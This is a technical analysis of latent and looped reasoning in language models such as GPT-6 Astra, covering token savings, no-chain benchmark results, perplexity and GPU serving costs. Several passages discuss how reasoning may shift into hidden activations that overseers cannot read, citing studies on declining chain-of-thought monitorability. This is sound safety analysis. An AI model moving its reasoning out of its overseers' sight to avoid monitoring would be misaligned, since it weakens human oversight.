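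The experiment also lacks a comparison with an ordinary model that has more layers. Raschka points out that a conventional increase in size might shorten the chain just as well.

### What is known about Astra's design

*The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported on September 1, 2026, that Astra uses recurrent depth. The claim came from an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026).

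Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of operations that must run one after another, which in a transformer depends mainly on how many layers run in sequence. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny the use of recurrence, and that OpenAI pointed to the same reply when asked for more detail. The design seems to have still been unconfirmed on December 5, when *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

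Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, partly because the method has worked well in published research. He also cites Pachocki's reply, but acknowledges that it would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The figure limits the total depth but not the number of loops, so it would also fit a model with as many layers as GPT-4 that runs them twice, or one with half as many that runs them four times.

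Pachocki's depth comparison with GPT-4 makes long runs of Coconut-style latent steps unlikely, because each step adds a full pass through the stack before the next written token. Coconut's six steps and LaTER's 40 to 50 would both exceed twice GPT-4's depth unless the stack were very shallow. This assumes that Pachocki measured depth from one written token to the next, as Hashim reads him.

OpenAI's descriptions also point to ordinary written reasoning. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company writes that its reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. "Internal" means that users don't see most of the chain, as has been the case since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The hidden chain still consists of text tokens.

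The depth figure also gives a rough idea of how many tokens looping could save. A written chain lets a model do more steps in sequence, because each new token starts another pass through the layers. If this were the chain's only use, a model twice as deep could do the same steps with half as many tokens. A larger saving would need another cause, such as fewer mistakes. This estimate is relative to GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Pachocki's figure doesn't give the difference in depth between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra replaced.

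### Astra's token use

OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, and the company's charts plot accuracy against output tokens at different settings. Raschka compared the curves for Astra and Sol. Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol at any given accuracy, though not necessarily across the whole range of settings.

The saving therefore depends on how someone uses the model. Users satisfied with Sol's accuracy can get the same results with fewer tokens by lowering Astra's effort setting, while those who always choose the highest setting get better answers but may save no tokens. OpenAI's benchmark tables list each model's best score at any setting, so they reflect the second kind of use.

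In the *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI also reports two results in which accuracy rose while token use fell. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of tasks and Sol on 30.3%, and OpenAI says Astra used "substantially fewer output tokens". On a newer set of flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, and Astra again used far fewer tokens.

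These two results are a poor measure of chain length. A model working on an exploit writes code and commands as well as reasoning, and it may try several approaches before one works. If Astra finds a working approach sooner, it writes less of all three. OpenAI's figures for OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, have the same problem. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations and Sol about 75, but fewer mouse clicks could account for much of that difference.

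OpenAI says directly that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. This supports the idea that the chain itself is shorter, but doesn't explain why.

### Whether greater ability is enough to shorten the chain

Raschka argues that Astra's shorter chains need no special explanation. His main evidence is a comparison of two models from the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, so a developer can cut tokens by 44% just by switching to the larger model. This is a larger cut than LaTER achieved on any of its models, though on different tasks.

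The drop in tokens that Du and colleagues measured between two versions of Claude Opus fits his argument. Conversely, the Russian business outlet Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a relatively small model with a long chain sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one.

Raschka's explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A model might first try 5 and 5, find that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. A better model might start with 3 and 7 and write about half as much.

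The text alone doesn't show how the better model did it. The model may have done less reasoning because its first guess was better. Or it may have done some of the reasoning in its hidden states, trying 5 and 5 and rejecting them there, and written only the pair that worked.

Comparing Luna with Sol doesn't settle this, because a bigger model also does more computation for each token. The comparison does show that a reasoning chain can get much shorter when, as far as anyone has reported, looping isn't the difference between the models, but it doesn't show that the missing reasoning was unnecessary. Raschka accepts part of this point in a shorter note on the same subject, writing that a model with more recurrent passes may need fewer reasoning tokens and do more of its computation in activations that no one can read as text, and that a larger model would have the same effect.

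Looping and greater ability are not fully separate explanations, because looping gives a model more computation per token, which can make it more capable. Researchers can test whether reasoning has moved out of the text by preventing the model from writing a chain of thought and seeing which problems it still solves.

### What Astra can do without a chain

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports this kind of test on 37 benchmarks. The model had to give a short answer immediately in 31 of them and write a longer piece of text in the other six. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 33 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points.

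The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the scores that OpenAI reports for Astra with written reasoning allowed.

| Test | GPT-5.5, no chain | Astra, no chain | Astra, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k (grade-school mathematics) | 84% | 97% | not given |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | not given |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% | 96.0% |
| N-hop lookup (up to ten lookups in sequence) | 63% | 100% | not given |
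| ARC-AGI-1 (finding rules in colored grids) | 28% | 92% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grids) | 1% | 55% | 95.0% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | not given |
| KenKen (arithmetic number grids) | 3% | 15% | not given |

Astra can now use hidden computation to solve many problems that GPT-5.5 could solve only with written working, if at all. The gain on competition mathematics is the most relevant to long reasoning chains, since much of the research on saving tokens uses such problems. Memorized answers could explain part of the improvement on published tests such as GPQA-Diamond, but they are less likely to explain the improvement on N-hop lookup, where each lookup depends on the previous result.

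Astra gets 97% of problems right without any reasoning chain on GSM1k, a set of problems written to resemble GSM8K. Coconut, CODI and LOTUS save tokens by compressing the chains for grade-school problems like these, so a good compression ratio on GSM8K gives little indication of what latent steps could save in a frontier model like Astra.

Harder problems still seem to need written reasoning. It adds about 7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 40 on ARC-AGI-2, though these gaps are approximate because the two sources may have used different questions. Astra also remains weak on Sudoku and KenKen without written reasoning. These puzzles require keeping many linked constraints consistent, often by trying a number and changing it later, and the greater ability of newer models has helped much less on them.

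#### Turning the scores into a time horizon

The same post tries to summarize the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon without a chain of thought was 3.0 minutes. A direct fit to the short-answer benchmarks gives 2.5 hours for Astra. That estimate has no meaningful upper limit because Astra scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in the full set.

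To get a usable estimate, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

The estimate depends heavily on the invented zeros. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the median rises from 21 minutes to 1.1 hours. A reader objected in the comments that the data don't show that Astra would fail every task of two hours or more. The estimate could also be too high. On the 16 benchmarks that give a usable individual estimate, the typical horizon is 2 to 3 minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the tests on which Astra does best. The accuracy scores are better evidence of progress than any of these horizons.

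#### Blank tokens in a frontier model

The testers also added irrelevant text, the numbers from 1 to N, to some questions. These numbers serve the same purpose as the pause tokens in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Adding 500 numbers raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 points from 77.1%. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was 3.7 points. But on one test of strategic reasoning, adding just ten numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points.

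The gain on mathematics is direct evidence that Astra can do useful reasoning at positions where the text contains nothing about the problem. The gain is also much larger than the one GPT-2 got from pause tokens on GSM8K. But an ordinary transformer can use such positions too, so the result doesn't show that Astra has loops.

### Perplexity and architecture

The tests without a written chain compare Astra with GPT-5.5, and the two models differ in many ways besides any looping. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. According to Инк, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It measured how well a model reasons without a written chain and how well it can control what its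 chain contains. Only the first measure bears on token savings.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures progress in pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log P(correct next token) over a set of documents, so lower is better. The paper reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45%.

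These differences look small, but OpenAI links them to large changes in what models can do. It says that GPT-4 was the model that could use a written chain of thought productively, which led to the later reasoning models. The November study found that as perplexity falls further, models also get better at reasoning without one. Some changes in architecture improved this ability too.

The first finding supports Raschka, because it means that better pretraining can reduce the need for written working without a change in architecture. The second limits his argument, because it means that architecture can also have an effect of its own. Pachocki, a senior author of the study, had written in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture changes. That is compatible with the study's findings if better pretraining would cause the trend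 by itself and some architectures add to it.

draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and reaches a similar conclusion, that improvements in architecture can raise a model's ability beyond what better perplexity brings. A correlation across successive models is still weak evidence about causes. Newer models usually have lower perplexity, but they also have more reinforcement learning and different training data.

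A model's ability to solve problems without a reasoning chain is also only indirect evidence about token savings, because a model may write out working that it doesn't need. For example, Ramji and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to skip its reasoning chains, without changing its architecture, and it still solved most of MATH500. How much Astra's new ability shortens its chains depends on how OpenAI trained it, including whether the training rewarded brevity.

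OpenAI's launch announcement compares Astra with other finished models. The company credits Astra's performance to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, any of which could have changed how much the model writes. A controlled test would instead train a looped model and a model with ordinary layers on the same data, with the same amount of computation and the same reinforcement learning, and compare the length of their written chains of thought at equal accuracy.

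## Whether fewer tokens mean less time, computation and money

A GPU running a language model reads the model's weights from memory and calculates with them. The number of positions it processes at once determines which step takes longer. A latent method can therefore save time for a single user and still raise costs for a company that serves thousands of users.

### One user and a busy server

A model with 3 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 GPU reads about 3 terabytes per second and does about 900 trillion operations per second. At those speeds, reading all the weights, which the GPU has to do in every pass, takes about 2 milliseconds. Processing one position takes about two operations per weight, or 6 billion in total, which takes about 0.0067 milliseconds. With one user, the GPU therefore spends almost all of its time reading weights.

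The same weights can serve many positions in one pass. If reading and calculating overlap perfectly, then

time per pass = max(2 ms, 0.0067 ms × positions in the pass)

Adding positions to a pass takes almost no extra time until there are about 300. Beyond that, the time grows in proportion to the number of positions. Providers use the spare capacity by batching many users' requests, and once the batch is full, cost depends on the number of position-passes (one position processed in one pass) instead of the number of sequential passes.

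Coconut and CODI process one position per pass, as a text model does, so most of their saving should remain when requests are batched. The saving shrinks somewhat because the question's positions now count too. In the invented example at the start, latency falls 5.5-fold but position-passes fall only 4-fold. LOTUS, PCCoT and KaVa, by contrast, save time by using spare capacity that a busy server doesn't have.

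With long chains, the KV cache can become the bottleneck. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't let one read serve several users. If one position's keys and values take 0.1 megabytes, a 10,000-token chain takes 1 gigabyte, and six such chains hold as much data as the weights. Generating each new token also requires reading the entries of all earlier ones, so total cache reading grows with the square of the length. Shortening a long chain can therefore reduce cache reading by a larger percentage than it reduces tokens. Trained LaTER cut tokens on AIME by 33%, from 15,730 to 10,575, which would remove about 55% of the cache reading.

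### More computation in less time: LOTUS

LOTUS runs 150 latent positions through six loops, or 900 position-passes. The equation in Fan and colleagues' paper also includes an initial pass before the first loop, which raises the count to 1,050. Attending to the finished latents when answering may take another pass over them, which would bring the total to 1,200. Their timings fit these higher counts, equivalent to seven or eight passes, better than six. With six latent positions, LOTUS's latent reasoning takes 111 ms, as long as 7.5 of CODI's passes.

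The written chain that LOTUS replaces has about 27 tokens. LOTUS therefore does about 39 times as much computation for its reasoning, but finishes in 40% of the time. The formula above shows how this speed advantage would change as more requests share the GPU.

| Requests in the batch | Written chain, 27 passes | LOTUS, 7 passes | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 ms | 14 ms | LOTUS, 3.9× |
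| 4 | 54 ms | 28 ms | LOTUS, 1.9× |
| 8 | 54 ms | 56 ms | about equal |
| 32 | 54 ms | 224 ms | written chain, 4.1× |
| 300 | 54 ms | 2,100 ms | written chain, 39× |

These are ideal times. Fan and colleagues measured 339 ms for the written chain, or about 12.5 ms per token instead of 2 ms. Most of the difference is probably software overhead, which a larger batch would barely increase. If every pass took at least 12.5 ms, the two methods would be equally fast at a batch of about 48 requests instead of 8. They tested only one request at a time, so nobody has published a measured crossover point.

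Wordier chains hardly change this. For sentence traces, LOTUS uses twice the width, 300 latent positions, so it needs 2,100 position-passes to replace about 70 tokens. Its thought phase is 6.9 times as fast for one user, but on the ideal GPU that advantage would disappear at 10 requests. Narrowing the blocks to five positions helps more. On structured traces, this lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and reduces the work to 210 position-passes, still about eight times the written chain's total.

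Text models can use the same spare capacity through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Fan and colleagues' written-chain baseline generates one token at a time, so the 2.5-fold speedup could be smaller against a text model that uses speculative decoding. Structured traces are short and repetitive, which should make them easy to draft.

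### The break-even point for recurrent depth

A looped transformer still writes its chain, but each token costs more. If a share f of the layers runs r times and the rest run once, then

cost per token = (1 − f) + f × r = 1 + f(r − 1)

A looped model that runs a fraction f of its layers r times per token uses the same total computation as before if its chain is 1/(1 + f(r − 1)) times as long. Running half the layers twice takes 1.5 times as much computation per token, so the chain must be a third shorter to compensate.

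| Design | Share looped | Times run | Cost per token | Chain must be shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the layers, twice | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5× | 33% |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 1 | 2 | 2× | 50% |
| Ouro-Thinking, 2.6B | 1 | 4 | 4× | 75% |
| Geiping and colleagues, 3.5B | 0.5 | 8 | 4.5× | 78% |
| Geiping and colleagues, 3.5B | 0.5 | 32 | 16.5× | 94% |

The formula slightly overstates the computation small models need, because they use the output matrix only once per token. According to Raschka, the embedding and output matrices make up about a quarter of Nanbeige's weights. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, so if the two matrices are the same size, the second loop multiplies the computation per token by 1.86, and the model must generate 46% fewer tokens to break even.

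The longer the question, the more a looped model has to shorten its chain to break even on computation, because it loops over the question's tokens too. With a 100-token question, a 1,000-token chain and a 100-token answer, a model that uses 1.5 times as much computation per position can process only 800 positions for the computation an ordinary model spends on 1,200. The chain has to shrink to 600 tokens, a 40% cut. With a 60-token question, a 25-token chain and a three-token answer, even removing the whole chain wouldn't be enough.

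All of these figures compare a looped model with the same layers run once. Raschka points out that 22 layers run twice need about as much computation and KV cache as 44 separate layers, and save only the memory for the weights. A looped model like this therefore doesn't need a shorter chain to keep its total computation about the same as an ordinary 44-layer model's. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved the cache size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

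### Why SMELT's saving is different

*SMELT* (2026), a study of looped models with up to 54 billion weights (excluding embeddings), makes this comparison more carefully. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts. Each token goes through only a few of them, so the model can have more weights without doing more computation per token.

In one example, the looped model runs the middle six of its 12 layers twice, so each token goes through 18 layers. To offset the extra computation, the researchers cut the length of the model's vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. This also removes weights, so they raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. The looped model is within 3% of the ordinary model in computation per token, 1% in total weights and 4% in KV cache.

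They then trained models of four sizes, fitted curves of prediction error against training computation, and estimated how much less computation the looped design needs to reach the same error. The saving was 6.8% to 10.0% at a budget of 10²⁰ operations and 14.7% to 18.0% at 10²¹. These estimates have large uncertainty, with a 95% interval of 1% to 22% for the 10.0% figure and 8% to 28% for the 18.0% figure.

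A developer makes this saving once, during training. By design, each generated token takes the same amount of computation as before, and *SMELT* doesn't measure the length of the models' reasoning chains. A developer could instead spend the full training budget and get a slightly better model. If that model wrote shorter chains, the whole reduction would be a saving, because each token would take no extra computation. A single user might still wait longer for each token, since 18 narrow layers in sequence can take more time than 12 wide ones.

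The result also depends on being able to add experts. Earlier work by Schwethelm and colleagues, which the study summarizes, compared looped and ordinary models without experts at equal computation, so the looped models had fewer weights. The looped models did worse, and running a layer r times was worth only about r^0.46 separate layers, or 1.4 layers for two runs.

### How the hybrid agents' costs were estimated

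Zou and colleagues report that their hybrid agents, which switch between text and latent steps, are 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as text agents and 2.7 to 3.7 times cheaper. The hybrid agents take 35.5% to 54.7% fewer steps, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The speed gain is close to this factor, as expected if all steps take about the same time.

Zou and colleagues measured the speed but estimated the cost. They counted one full pass of the model for every text or latent step, then converted the computation to dollars at $2.50 per H100-hour, assuming the GPU runs at 10% of its peak speed. This comes to about $0.007 per quadrillion operations. The 10% assumption affects the dollar amounts but not the cost ratios between the two agents, because it applies equally to both.

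If every step takes about the same amount of computation, the ratio of total computation should nearly equal the ratio of steps, but for the smaller models it doesn't. Assuming two operations per weight at each step, dividing the reported computation by twice the number of weights gives the approximate number of steps behind each estimate.

| Model | Operations per question, text to hybrid | Cost ratio | Steps implied by the operations | Steps reported elsewhere in the paper |
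|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 51.2 to 13.9 trillion | 3.7× | 6,400 to 1,700 | 1,900 to 1,200 |
| 8B | 62.5 to 17.2 trillion | 3.6× | 3,900 to 1,100 | 2,300 to 1,100 |
| 14B | 66.9 to 25.1 trillion | 2.7× | 2,400 to 900 | 2,200 to under 1,000 |

The figures roughly agree at 14B, but at 4B the cost estimate implies more than three times as many steps for the text agent as the paper reports elsewhere. The two sets of figures may average over different tasks, but the description of the estimate doesn't explain the gap, so the step ratio is a safer guide to cost than the 3.7-fold figure. On MATH500 and AIME alone, where the 14B agent takes only 6% fewer steps, the same method would give a cost saving of about 6%.

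The estimate also leaves out prompts and tool results, which both agents have to read. One search can return ten snippets of 1,000 characters each, or roughly 2,500 tokens, which is more than either 14B agent generates in total. With one such search per question, the text agent would process about 4,700 positions and the hybrid agent about 3,500, so the saving in position-passes would fall from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold. The dollar saving would fall less, because reading happens in parallel and so costs less per position than writing.

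### Serving software and training

Standard serving software is designed to take a token as each new input, but a latent step is a vector with no entry in the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues had to extend vLLM, a widely used serving program, and verl, a framework for reinforcement learning, because neither directly supports mixing text and latent steps over several turns. Their version tracks whether each request in a batch is generating text, taking latent steps or waiting for a tool.

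Hybrid agents also complicate memory management. While a text agent waits for a tool, the provider can delete its KV cache and rebuild it later from the text. Text alone can't restore latent steps, so Zou and colleagues keep the cache across turns. During training, they replay stored latent vectors, and a provider could do the same instead of keeping the cache. For a 14B model, each vector takes about 10 kilobytes, which is small compared with the cache. This engineering problem seems solvable, but a provider would have to solve it before saving any money.

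The token counts leave out training. LOTUS trains for 30 epochs on about 385,000 problems. Across all stages, that takes about 27,000 latent position-passes per problem, around 33 times as many as the same number of epochs on 27-token chains would take. At Zou and colleagues' rate, and counting the backward pass as twice the forward one, those passes cost roughly $1,300 for the 3B model. That is a small sum, but answering more questions would never offset the extra training computation, because LOTUS also computes more for every answer, though it answers sooner.

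The hybrid agents can recover their training cost if they are used enough. After fine-tuning, the mathematics version went through 200 rounds of reinforcement learning with 512 attempts per round. By the paper's own estimate, the 14B agent saves $294 per million questions. At that rate, it would take about 34 million questions to recover each $10,000 of training cost beyond what a text agent needs. A popular product could realistically handle that many questions, but most research models could not.

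### Costs that can't be compared directly

Comparing dollar figures from different systems can mislead even when each figure is correct. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million weights that reasons by repeatedly updating its hidden state and writes only the answer. On the colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the model solves 29.5% of 400 public tasks with two attempts each. Each task costs $0.0007, based on 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 GPU at $3 per hour.

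They compare this with GPT-5.6 Luna at its low effort setting, which scores 34.2% for $0.040 per task on the test's public leaderboard, and conclude that their model is about 57 times cheaper. But OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026, and the leaderboard didn't yet reflect this. At the new price, their model is about 11 times cheaper.

The remaining factor of 11 still comes from an uneven comparison. BDH-CQ's cost covers only rented hardware for the seconds it is in use, while an API price can also cover idle machines, staff and profit. BDH-CQ was trained on ARC-style puzzles, while Luna is a general-purpose model that most likely has far more weights. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) notes that published systems were tested under somewhat different protocols and treats cost differences between them as rough indications.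 Above all, Engdahl and colleagues don't report a version of their model that writes out its reasoning, so the low cost could come from the model's small size and narrow training as much as from latent reasoning.

Similarly, using fewer tokens doesn't always save money. Switching from Luna to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol cuts tokens by 44%, but it lowers the cost of those tokens only if Sol's price per token is less than 1.8 times Luna's.

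### What shorter text saves on its own

Developers can also shorten written chains without using latent steps. Each token removed this way saves a full pass through the model, whether the server is busy or idle, and the shorter chains need no new serving software. The simplest method is to prompt the model for brief reasoning. This needs no training, but the model may still write a long chain or leave out steps it needs.

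Token pruning, the method behind TokenSkip, trains the model on shortened reasoning chains. For example, "Bella buys 18 packs of 12 chocolates, which makes 216" might become "18 packs 12, 216". The numbers stay in the text, so the model can use their exact values in later steps.

Reinforcement learning can also penalize length directly, for example with

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.2 × tokens / 10,000

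With the length penalty, two correct attempts of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens get rewards of 0.92 and 0.84. GRPO scores each attempt against its group, so the shorter one gets a positive advantage and the longer one a negative advantage. Without the penalty, both would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair. But GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so in this pair the 0.08 difference in reward counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would. If every attempt in a group is wrong, the penalty trains the model to give wrong answers in fewer tokens. A designer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to correct attempts.

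A few of the studies above include a text model trained to write less, which makes it possible to estimate what latent steps add. The table gives mean token counts, including any latent steps or reserved tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test and model | Original text | Shorter text | Latent or reserved tokens | Extra cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-14B (LaTER) | 15,730 (70.0%) | 12,687 (73.3%) | 10,575 (80.0%) | 17% |
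| MATH500, Qwen3-14B (LaTER) | 3,472 (93.4%) | 3,014 (94.0%) | 2,541 (96.4%) | 16% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-14B (LaTER) | 6,301 (62.6%) | 5,885 (61.1%) | 3,885 (63.1%) | 34% |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B (Abstract Chain-of-Thought) | 1,671 (92.6%) | 394 (85.8%) | 144 (90.8%) | 63% |
| Grade-school sets, Qwen3-4B (Selective Latent Thinking) | 70 (79.2%) | about 40 (73.5%) | 34 (73.5%) | 15% |

The 63% figure depends on a weak text baseline. The latent version uses only 15% fewer tokens than iCoT, which reached 88.6% with 169 tokens and no reinforcement learning. With that comparison, GPQA is the only test here where the latent version is more than about a sixth shorter than the best short-text alternative.

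Even these text baselines may be longer than necessary. The LaTER control learned from shorter solutions but had no reward for brevity. In the grade-school comparison, reinforcement learning rewarded the latent method for using fewer text tokens, while TokenSkip learned from pruned reasoning chains. The table omits the hybrid agents because Zou and colleagues didn't test a text agent trained to be brief.
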